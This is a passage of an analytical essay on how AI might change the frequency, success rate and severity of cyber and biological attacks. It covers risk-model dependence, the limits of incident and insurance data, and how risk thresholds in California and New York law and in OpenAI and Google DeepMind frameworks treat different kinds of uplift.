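Terrorism researchers argued about these problems long before anyone modeled AI uplift. Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond to N, p and severity. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its parts, that the resulting risks can't simply be added up, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget. He also thought the three numbers were ambiguous, because the formula represents an intelligent opponent's choices as probabilities instead of modeling how the opponent pursues goals.

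Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested game theory as an additional tool.

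Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the attacker acts on information the defender may not have. In one of their examples, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each.

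Although B looks like the obvious plan to defend against, splitting the defences between A and B can save more lives if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. He then chooses B with probability 60% and otherwise falls back on A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000.

The next table extends the calculation to an attacker who learns nothing and to one who can check both plans and chooses A if both would work:

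| What the attacker can find out | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, defend against B | Expected deaths, split defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because he sometimes decides not to attack. Checking both plans does make an attack least likely, but it makes a successful attack more likely than if he learns nothing. AI that helped attackers test their plans could likewise lead to fewer attempts but more harm.

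Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent this record of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B, and A's overall rate is higher only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen defences against A. If that pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

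Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at a realistic scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

They are right about the logic, but invented examples can't show how large the errors usually are. Their claim that experts predict conflicts slightly worse than chance also rests on research into political forecasting, which may have little bearing on estimates of routine crime. The individual choices of thousands of fraudsters partly average out, so last year's totals are some guide to next year's. An analyst has no such average when a state or terrorist group is choosing one major target. The objection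 is therefore strongest for rare, large attacks, which determine the tail.

### How SaferAI's models treat dependence

SaferAI's cyber models include some dependence between factors. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and a more capable AI can raise several factors at once. Drawing each run's values from a single expert also adds some dependence.

A higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this relationship and leave it to future work.

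SaferAI's researchers also concede that their models hold defences constant as AI improves. They say a fuller model would have to include how fast each side adopts AI, and they expect small infrastructure operators to adopt it more slowly than attackers.

They say they could have modeled dependence with copulas, which join separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. They chose not to, because experts would have to estimate additional parameters, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. This is a reasonable concern, since each expert already has a lot to estimate. But leaving out a correlation amounts to estimating it as zero, which is probably a poor estimate for the correlation between success and the number of attackers.

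### Remedies and the data they need

If the cause of the dependence is known, the analyst can add it to the model as a shared parent variable. In the opening example, this variable is the strength of AI. The model then needs the probability of strong AI, plus values for N, p and harm at each strength, so it has seven numbers instead of three. Attacker skill could be another parent, but estimating its effects requires records that separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, as in Brown and Cox's table.

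A copula can represent dependence whose cause is unknown. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) recommends the normal copula, which needs a distribution for each variable and a rank correlation for each pair, a measure of how closely their orderings match. Three variables need three correlations, and ten need 45. *RWP on Correlations and Dependencies Among All Risk Sources Report* (2006), written for actuaries, describes a simple way to produce such correlations in a simulation. The analyst draws values for each variable separately, then reorders them to change which values occur together. Each variable keeps the same values, as in the two versions of the opening example.

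Experts can estimate the correlations when there is no data. Clemen and Reilly suggest giving the expert a percentile for one variable and asking for the expected percentile of the other. For example, if attempts are at their 90th percentile and the expert expects the success rate to be at its 70th, the rank correlation is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Even a moderate positive correlation among N, p and mean harm raises expected annual harm and makes annual harm more uncertain. Suppose each of the three has a lognormal distribution whose 90% range runs from a third of its median to three times its median. If every pair has a rank correlation of 0.5, expected annual harm is twice what it would be if the three were independent. The 90% range for annual harm also widens, from a factor of 6.7 either side of its median to a factor of 15.

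The normal copula can't represent a relationship that changes direction, such as attempts that rise with the success rate until defenders react, then fall. It also makes the variables less connected at their extremes. At a correlation of 0.5, if one variable is in its top 5%, the other has about a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. For the top 1%, the chance is only 13%. A model of catastrophic attacks that uses this copula could therefore still understate how often attempts, success and harm are all high at once.

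An analyst can use a few complete scenarios instead of specifying correlations. For example, defenders might adopt AI early in one scenario and late in another, and each scenario has its own N, p and S(x). The analyst must make a full set of estimates for every scenario and assign it a probability. However, the curve can change shape between scenarios, and readers can see which assumptions belong together.

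Predicting how attackers will react to an untried defence requires a model of their decisions. Cox proposes a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best outcome. The defender needs to know the attacker's goals, options, costs and information, which are hard to learn for one group and even harder to learn for hundreds.

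When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. The defender has to list what the attacker might find out, but doesn't need to estimate how likely each item is. In the example with two plans, defending only against B could leave 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defences never leaves more than 144,000. If the attacker learns nothing, however, splitting leaves 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B.

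Analysts can also ask experts to forecast total harm directly, as Halstead and Righetti did for worms. An expert can allow for profits, defences and copycats without describing each connection. SaferAI's researchers worry that experts would imagine different scenarios without saying so, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. They would like to collect both direct and detailed estimates, and use the totals to check the detailed models. If experts' separate answers multiplied to 80 units of harm but their direct forecasts averaged 140, the analyst would have reason to ask whether the experts expect attempts, success and harm to rise together.

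## What incident data can show about which part has changed

Records of real attacks can test these estimates, as long as each kind of uplift affects the records differently. In the example with five curves, the changes that triple expected annual harm would produce these records:

| Change | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Successful attacks per year | Sizes of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
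| Baseline | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Half below $1.6m |
| Attempts × 3 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | Same |
| Success × 3 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | Same |
| Harm × 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | None below $3m, half below $4.8m |
| Exponent 1.125 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Half below $1.9m, but more very large losses |
| New class | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Same, plus a $10bn loss every 167 years on average |

Data on successful attacks alone can't show whether the number of attempts (N) or the success rate (p) has risen, because the frequency of successful attacks depends only on the product N·p. A longer record only makes the estimate of that product more precise.

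The number of failed attempts would show whether attempts or the success rate had changed, because it rises from 990 to 2,970 if attempts triple and falls to 970 if the success rate triples. But organisations record failures haphazardly. Suppose AI triples the success rate while better monitoring raises the share of failures that defenders notice from 20% to 60%. Recorded failures then rise from 198 to 582, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that attempts had tripled.

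### How long each change takes to detect

One year of data is enough to detect a rise from 10 to 30 successful attacks a year. The chance of 17 or more attacks in a year is 2.7% at the old rate and 99.6% at the new rate.

A tripling of harm per attack can be detected even sooner if the records include small losses. At baseline, 81% of attacks cost less than $3 million, so the probability of three in a row above that amount is only 0.7%. But if the records include only losses above a high threshold, the change looks like an increase in frequency.

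A lower tail exponent takes much longer to detect. An estimate of α from n losses has a standard error of about α/√n. A fall from 1.5 to 1.125 equals two standard errors when 2 × 1.5/√n = 0.375, or n = 64. At ten attacks a year, collecting that many losses takes over six years. Even then, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the fall, because the estimate is as likely to be above 1.125 as below it. An 80% chance requires about 110 attacks, or 11 years.

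This assumes that the analyst knows the old exponent exactly and sees every loss above $1 million. If he has to estimate the old exponent too, he needs about 100 attacks from before the change and 100 from after it to reach two standard errors. If he sees only losses of $10 million or more, collecting 64 of them would take 85 years, because attacks that large happen 0.75 times a year with the lower exponent.

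If the new class of attack occurs at a rate of 0.006 a year, there is a 94% chance of seeing none in ten years. It would take 500 years of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single attack would still be strong evidence of the new class, because the baseline curve predicts an attack of $10 billion or more only once every 100,000 years.

Early data are therefore likely to show only a change in frequency, even if the tail has also become heavier. Suppose AI triples attempts and also lowers α to 1.125. After a year with 30 attacks, an analyst is almost certain to detect the higher frequency but has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the heavier tail. The analyst would probably report that attacks had tripled and severity had not changed. The fitted curve would predict 0.0009 attacks a year costing $1 billion or more, when the true figure is 0.013.

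### Letting frequency and size depend on AI use

Actuaries have a method for studying changes in frequency and severity together. Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert developed it in *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates* (2016) for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, human error, failed systems and outside events. A covariate is any variable that might explain the losses, such as the type of business or the year.

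The analyst first picks a high threshold u and keeps only the losses above it. These arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ. The chance that one of them exceeds u by more than y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

In the generalized Pareto distribution, the scale β stretches all the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent is α = 1/ξ, so a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.125 is a rise in ξ from 0.67 to 0.89.

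The method then lets λ, ξ and β vary with the covariates. For a category k and time t, the frequency is

log λ = f(k) + h(t)

where f(k) is a constant for each category and h(t) is a smooth curve. Similar equations describe the shape and the scale. The likelihood splits into one part for frequency and another for size, so the analyst can fit them separately. To stop the curves from following every random jump in the data, the fitting procedure penalises sharp bends.

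In a talk under the same title, Hofert (2014) applied the model to 1,387 publicly reported events since 1980, of which 950 had a known loss. The threshold was the median loss, about £11 million. In the best model, frequency and scale changed over time, but the shape depended only on the line of business. The tail may still have changed, because with about 475 losses above the threshold and ξ near 1, a difference in shape between the first and second halves of the data would have to be nearly 0.4 to reach two standard errors. Hofert thought changes in reporting probably caused the rise in frequency.

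*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* applied the same approach to cyber losses. Its database had more than 132,000 events, but only 3,792 included both a monetary loss and the necessary company details. Between 2008 and 2020, extortion and phishing became more frequent, while privacy violations, identity fraud and malicious data breaches became less frequent. The paper also describes extortion, phishing and malicious breaches as increasingly severe. But by its own rule for reading the coefficients, the tails of all three became lighter, and only the other parameter for loss size moved towards larger losses. A reported rise in severity can therefore mean that typical losses grew while extreme ones became relatively rarer.

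AI use could enter such a model as another covariate. Let a be the share of attackers in a category who use AI at a given time:

log λ = f(k) + h(t) + b·a

Going from no AI use to universal use then multiplies attack frequency by e^b. Adding corresponding terms to the equations for ξ and β would show whether AI use changes the tail or the scale of the severity distribution.

If AI use rises equally in every category, the analyst can't separate its effect from the time curve h(t). Separating them requires categories in which attackers adopted AI at different rates. Suppose one type of fraud becomes 50% more frequent as half of its perpetrators start using AI, while another, in which nobody uses AI, becomes 10% more frequent. Adoption by half the attackers then multiplies frequency by 1.5/1.1, or 1.36, which implies that adoption by all of them would multiply it by (1.5/1.1)², or 1.86. This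 estimate is right only if everything else affected both types of fraud equally.

Even with a good covariate, a tripling of harm in a power-law tail would still appear as a change in frequency, because the model uses only losses above a threshold. The model also can't estimate the effect of AI on a class of attack that hasn't happened yet.

The hardest part would be measuring a, because attackers don't disclose their use of AI and investigators often can't infer it from the evidence attackers leave behind. Characteristics of the victim are easier to measure. *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates* found that firms with more of certain internal control weaknesses had more severe losses. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, suggests that insurers may give more weight to covariates for vulnerability and resilience, which they can measure without knowing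 anything about the attacker.

### Insurers' claims in 2025

Insurance claims are among the more useful records because insurers know how many policies they have sold and so can calculate a rate. Two insurers with large cyber businesses published figures for 2025. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) groups American clients by revenue. Coalition's data cover more than 100,000 policyholders in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany. Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026) gives its overall figures, and Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives those for two types of email-related crime. In the table, the last column combines the changes in the other two:

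| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Claims per policy | Average claim | Claim cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb, US, revenue of $1bn or more | −34% | +100% | +31% |
| Chubb, US, $100m to $999m | −13% | +23% | +6% |
| Chubb, US, under $100m | +15% | −34% | −24% |
| Coalition, all claims | +3% | −19% | −17% |
| Coalition, business email compromise | +15% | −28% | −17% |
| Coalition, funds transfer fraud | −18% | −14% | −29% |

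No single change to the risk curve fits all six rows. Large American companies had fewer but more expensive incidents, while small ones had more incidents that cost less. If AI had mainly made fraudulent messages cheaper and more convincing, both email-related crimes should have become more frequent, but only one did. That doesn't rule out uplift, because better defences could have hidden it.

The insurers' explanations mostly concern victims and courts. Chubb attributes the higher cost of large claims to business interruption and to lawsuits over privacy and data breaches. Its claims in Europe and the UK are smaller, and those from medium and large companies are less frequent, which it attributes largely to the lack of such lawsuits there. Severity is also rising in Europe, but more steadily. In Australia and New Zealand, frequency has fallen considerably since 2021, while severity has generally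 risen. Comparisons between regions are rough because Chubb's threshold for a large company is $1 billion of revenue in the United States but $500 million in Europe.

Coalition credits stronger security and faster incident response for its smaller losses, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Coalition (2026) also reports that initial ransom demands rose 47%, but 86% of businesses refused to pay. Initial demands are a poor measure of harm because they reflect what attackers hope to get.

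A change over one year is also weak evidence when losses have a heavy tail. In the invented country, a single $25 million attack nearly doubles the average loss of an ordinary year, and one that large happens every 12 or 13 years even if the distribution stays the same. A one-year change in frequency can mislead too. Chubb's rate for large American companies was about nine claims per 100 policies in 2022 and 2023, 15 in 2024 and ten in 2025, so the fall in 2025 mostly reversed a one-year jump. The average large claim had already more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, judging by the 586% rise since 2021 reported in Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026).

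Policy terms also matter. A client with a higher deductible, the part of a loss it pays itself, makes fewer but larger claims. With α = 1.5, raising every deductible by a third would cut the number of claims by about 35% and raise the average claim by a third. That could explain the whole fall in claim frequency among Chubb's large clients, but not the doubling of their average claim.

Other insurance sources disagree about whether severity is rising or falling. Recamara, in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, cites the insurer Allianz, which found that severity had fallen somewhat, and the broker Lockton, which found that both frequency and severity had risen. Law enforcement data are scarcer. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) examined complaints to the French gendarmerie and found no significant change over time in the frequency of large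 damages, but its data end too early to cover current AI.

### How much of this anyone attributes to AI

None of these claims figures includes an estimate of the share that AI caused. Chubb says attackers' use of language models is growing nearly as fast as consumers' use, but doesn't give a number. It also describes Anthropic as the victim of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, although the campaign used Anthropic's model to attack other organisations. Recamara reports that the credit rating company Moody's concluded that AI had so far amplified existing techniques without creating new categories of threat. This fits higher frequency better than a new class of attack, but a class as rare as the one in the example would probably not have appeared yet.

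*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites the most direct figure, from a 2026 IBM report that found AI-driven attacks had risen 56% in a year. But attackers may just have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. If 16 of 100 attacks used AI in one year and 25 of 100 in the next, AI-driven attacks would have risen 56% while the total stayed the same.

IBM sells security products, and Chubb and Coalition sell both insurance and security services. All three benefit when customers fear AI attacks, and the insurers also benefit when customers believe that their services work. Chubb reports that the share of intrusions that began with a software flaw fell from nearly 22% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, and links the fall to its programme of warnings to clients. But the share would also fall if attackers did more phishing. The companies' interests are a reason to trust the claims counts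 more than the explanations for them.

### Changes in reporting

Victims often keep attacks secret to protect their reputation. If the same share of attacks goes unreported at every size and in every year, the recorded curve is too low but has the right shape, and the ratio between two years is still correct. If that share changes between years, the result looks like a change in frequency.

A change in reporting can look like a change in the tail if it depends on the size of the loss. Suppose victims used to report every attack, but now report only 10% of $1 million losses, 24% of $10 million losses, 56% of $100 million losses and everything above about $460 million. If the reported share follows a power law between these points, the recorded losses have an exponent of 1.125 up to $460 million, although the true exponent is still 1.5. The only sign that reporting had changed would be a fall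 in recorded attacks from ten a year to about 1.3.

Delays in recording incidents also cause errors. The cyber-loss database showed fewer events after 2016, partly because recent ones had not been added yet. An analyst who compared the latest year with earlier ones would underestimate any recent uplift.

Public databases of AI incidents are even harder to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that incident counts mix the willingness to report, the amount of AI use and the harm per use. As a test, they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD's database, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general news stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

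Estimates based on company data and surveys show that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while relevant conversations tripled. The number of harmful conversations per relevant conversation therefore fell by almost half.

The same method fails for attacks. Mengesha and colleagues had to label cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable" because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Even with better data, the method would not fully separate the mechanisms, because harm per use depends on both the probability of success and the severity.

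New incident-reporting laws will help only a little. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a few leading developers and only severe events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither state law requires publication or would supply the routine counts of failed attacks needed to separate N from p.

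### One forecast that fits every mechanism

Biological attacks are too rare for incident data to be analysed, so researchers ask experts instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey behind the GovAI paper mentioned earlier. In that survey, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. One capability behind this rise was AI matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

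Any of the mechanisms could produce this rise. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the baseline curve has α = 1 above 10,000 deaths. Each change below raises the yearly risk at 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%:

| Change | Epidemics per year with 10 million deaths or more |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00003 |
| Attempts or success × 5 | 0.00015 |
| Deaths per epidemic × 5 | 0.00015 |
| Tail exponent falls from 1 to 0.3 | 0.0038 |
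| New class, at least 10 million deaths each, 0.012 a year | 0.012 |

The same survey answer is therefore compatible with an 80-fold range in the frequency of the worst epidemics. Righetti avoids this ambiguity by modeling uplift as the number of additional people who become able to attack, which a laboratory trial can partly test.

The survey's questions about safeguards give a slight hint about whether the experts had frequency or severity in mind. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures mainly restrict who can make a virus, so the experts may have been thinking mostly of more attempts or a higher success rate. But the measures could also keep attackers from making deadlier viruses.

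Incident data won't soon show whether the risk has risen at all, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the baseline risk and 86% at the higher one.

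## What the choice means for thresholds, safeguards and insurance

Regulators, AI developers and insurers have to set limits, choose safeguards and price insurance before there is enough incident data to tell whether AI has changed the frequency or the severity of attacks. A decision that suits a rise in attempted attacks can be badly wrong if AI has instead made extremely severe attacks more likely.

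### Two kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk an organisation will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds with a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, from thresholds with several pairs. Regulators in other industries seem to prefer several pairs, at least for risks of death. An expected-value threshold limits the area under the risk curve, while a pair such as "$1 billion, once in 500 years" limits the curve's height at one point.

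Suppose a regulator in the invented country considers two rules. One limits expected annual harm to $100 million, and the other allows attacks of $1 billion or more at most 0.002 times a year. The table applies both to the five changes that each triple expected annual harm, and to a fivefold rise in attempts:

| Change | Expected annual harm | Attacks of $1bn or more per year | $100m limit | 0.002 limit |
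|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts or success × 3 | $90m | 0.0009 | Passes | Passes |
| Harm × 3 | $90m | 0.0016 | Passes | Passes |
| Exponent 1.125 | $90m | 0.0042 | Passes | Fails |
| New class | $90m | 0.0063 | Passes | Fails |
| Attempts × 5 | $150m | 0.0016 | Fails | Passes |

An AI model that lowers the tail exponent α or makes a new class of attack possible passes the first rule but fails the second. A model that only multiplies the number of attempts by five fails the first rule and passes the second.

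When a limit applies to a single amount of damage, the amount the regulator chooses can determine which kind of uplift it restricts more. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. If the amount is $10 million, tripling the attempts raises the yearly chance of at least one such attack by 34 points, and the new class raises it by 0.4. At $1 billion, the increases are 0.06 and 0.6 points, so the new class has the larger effect.

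Setting limits at several levels of harm avoids this problem. Safety regulators often draw these limits as a line on an F/N diagram, which shows an activity's risk curve for deaths by plotting the frequency F of accidents against the number of deaths N. The activity is acceptable if its curve stays below the line. A line that covers every level of harm also limits expected annual harm, if the area under it is finite.

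### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which say what a model must be able to do before it needs more safeguards. They don't think companies should use risk thresholds directly to decide whether to release a model, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. To set a capability threshold, a company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model to find the capabilities that would push the risk above that level.

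The risk model has to specify a mechanism before it can do this. The next table shows the largest change that each rule would allow if AI changed only one thing:

| What AI changes | Most that the $100m limit allows | Most that the 0.002 limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or success | × 3.3 | × 6.3 |
| Harm per attack | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| Tail exponent, from 1.5 | Down to 1.11 | Down to 1.23 |
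| New class of $10bn attacks | Once in 143 years | Once in 594 years |

Compared with the expected-harm limit, the frequency limit allows nearly twice as large a rise in attempts but only a quarter as many attacks of the new class.

The frequency limit suits a regulator who worries about disasters, but it is harder to check. If α could be 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5, estimates of expected annual harm differ by a factor of 3.7, while estimates of the frequency of billion-dollar attacks differ by a factor of 16. The middle exponent gives 0.0013 such attacks a year, which is below the limit, but the average over all three exponents is 0.0022, which is above it. The regulator therefore has to specify which of these figures must stay below the limit. Koessler and colleagues list the treatment of uncertainty among the choices involved in setting a threshold.

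They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. To stay under the 0.002 limit, a developer would only have to argue that α is 1.25 instead of 1.2. With 100 recorded attacks, the standard error of α is about 0.12, so nobody could use those records to prove that 1.25 was wrong.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers know when they are approaching one. They propose Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. This would make the assumptions visible, but a network whose final output is average harm would have the same blind spot as the $100 million rule.

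### What the laws count as catastrophic

California and New York have set a threshold for the severity of harm but not for its frequency. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York adopted the same definition when it amended its RAISE Act.

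"Foreseeable and material" sets no numerical threshold, so a developer and a regulator could agree that a model causes a billion-dollar attack once in 500 years and still disagree about whether the law's definition applies. The amendment bill for the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires them to publish how they do it.

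The two laws count harm from a "single incident", which excludes most of the harm that comes from a high volume of attacks. In Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime model, AI adds $67.9 billion of harm a year, but less than $10 million of that comes from attacks that cost $1 billion or more each. An AI model could therefore add tens of billions of dollars in fraud without creating a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. This may be sensible, since other laws deal with fraud, but complying with these two laws doesn't show that a model's total harm is small.

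The definition also depends on what the AI does. It covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It would probably not cover a hacker who used AI to write a worm and then directed the attack himself, even if the worm caused $10 billion in damage, though it would cover a terrorist who got the same kind of help with a biological virus. For cyberattacks, the law therefore mainly covers uplift from autonomous agents.

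New York's bill contains a rule about the baseline. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the bill regulates. A developer therefore can't exclude the risk from information just because an older AI model already provides it.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm, and their dollar thresholds differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, includes the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy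 hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition may change, because Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

The threshold affects which mechanism looks most dangerous. At $1 billion, the new class in the example raises the frequency of attacks 20-fold and the lower exponent raises it 13-fold. At $200 billion, the lower exponent raises it 97-fold and the new class has no effect, because attacks in that class cost $10 billion each. The definition in the Preparedness Framework also doesn't specify that the harm must come from a single incident. If many small losses can be added together, three years of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' model would exceed $200 billion.

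OpenAI's governance framework distinguishes the two mechanisms in words, saying that AI could enable severe cyberattacks by lowering the barriers to entry or by increasing the impact of an operation. The two upper cyber levels in its Preparedness Framework, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, follow roughly the same division. The framework justifies the High level on the grounds that a model could automate existing attacks and increase their volume, and the Critical level on the grounds that a single actor could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. This shows that OpenAI believes the right end of the curve could rise, but not by how much, because the level is defined by capability.

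Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closer to combining the two kinds of limit. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. If severe means $1 billion or more per attack, expected harm at that scale is $0.9 million a year in the invented country at baseline. It rises to $2.8 million when attempts triple, $4.9 million when harm triples, $38 million with the lower exponent and $61 million with the new class. A numerical limit on this expected harm would cover large attacks and also reflect how far they exceed the cut-off, which a frequency limit does not measure. However, the threshold gives no number for either the harm or the scale.

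The Forum found that companies' cyber thresholds mostly cover help for people with little skill and attacks that run without human intervention. They generally don't cover what AI does for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. The Forum also leaves open how to compare uplift spread over many novices with uplift that lets one attacker do something much larger. The two affect opposite ends of the curve, as in the earlier example with novices and specialists, so a threshold for novices can work as intended and still miss most of the change in the tail.

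### Which part a safeguard changes

Account checks, bans and rate limits mainly reduce the number of attempts. Refusing requests and withholding capabilities from the public mainly reduce the chance of success. Working backups and faster containment reduce the harm from attacks that succeed. Blocking a rare and very harmful capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software that runs on millions of computers, may prevent a whole class of attack.

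A safeguard can affect more than one term in the risk model. A ban that delays a novice by two weeks lowers his chance of finishing in time, which is why Clymer and colleagues count it under the probability of success. Refusals may also discourage people from starting. A rate limit could increase harm per attack if attackers save their requests for the most valuable targets.

Safeguards on an AI model can remove only the uplift that model provides. If AI has raised attempts from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, and bans stop half of the additional attempts, 2,000 remain. Perfect bans would still leave the original 1,000. Patching, backups and police work are not limited in this way, because they also affect attackers who never used AI.

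The next table makes a more generous assumption, that a safeguard halves all attempts or all harm. It gives the number of attacks of $1 billion or more per year, compared with 0.00032 at baseline:

| What AI has changed | No safeguard | Attempts halved | Harm per attack halved | New class blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts × 3 | 0.00095 | 0.00047 | 0.00034 | 0.00095 |
| Exponent 1.125 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0042 |
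| New class | 0.0063 | 0.0032 | 0.0061 | 0.0003 |

Halving attempts and halving harm both reduce expected annual harm from $90 million to $45 million in every row. If AI has only tripled the attempts, halving the harm makes billion-dollar attacks almost as rare as they were at baseline. In the new-class row, halving the harm barely changes how often they happen, because a $10 billion attack reduced to $5 billion is still above the billion-dollar threshold. Only the block helps much in that row, and it doesn't help against the other two changes.

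### Why halving attempts can't undo a heavier tail

With the lower exponent and half as many attempts, the curve is 5·x^(−1.125), with x in millions of dollars. Dividing this by the baseline curve gives

5·x^(−1.125) / (10·x^(−1.5)) = 0.5·x^0.375

This ratio equals 1 at x = 2^(1/0.375), or about $6.3 million. Below that, the safeguard more than offsets the heavier tail, so the country has fewer attacks than before AI. Above it, the country has more attacks than before, with 6.7 times the baseline frequency at $1 billion and 16 times at $10 billion.

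A stronger safeguard of the same kind only moves the crossing point. It would have to prevent 92% of attempts to bring billion-dollar attacks back to baseline, and 97% for $10 billion attacks. Without an upper limit on harm, it would have to prevent every attempt to bring attacks at all levels of harm back to baseline, because x^0.375 keeps growing with x. Even if no attack could cost more than $150 billion, it would have to prevent over 98% of attempts.

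Halving the harm from every attack has the same weakness. On a power-law tail, it divides the frequency of large attacks by 2^α, which is 2.2 when α is 1.125, so the curve moves down without getting steeper. Several studies of cyber losses found α below 1, in which case halving the harm reduces the frequency of large attacks less than halving the number of attempts does.

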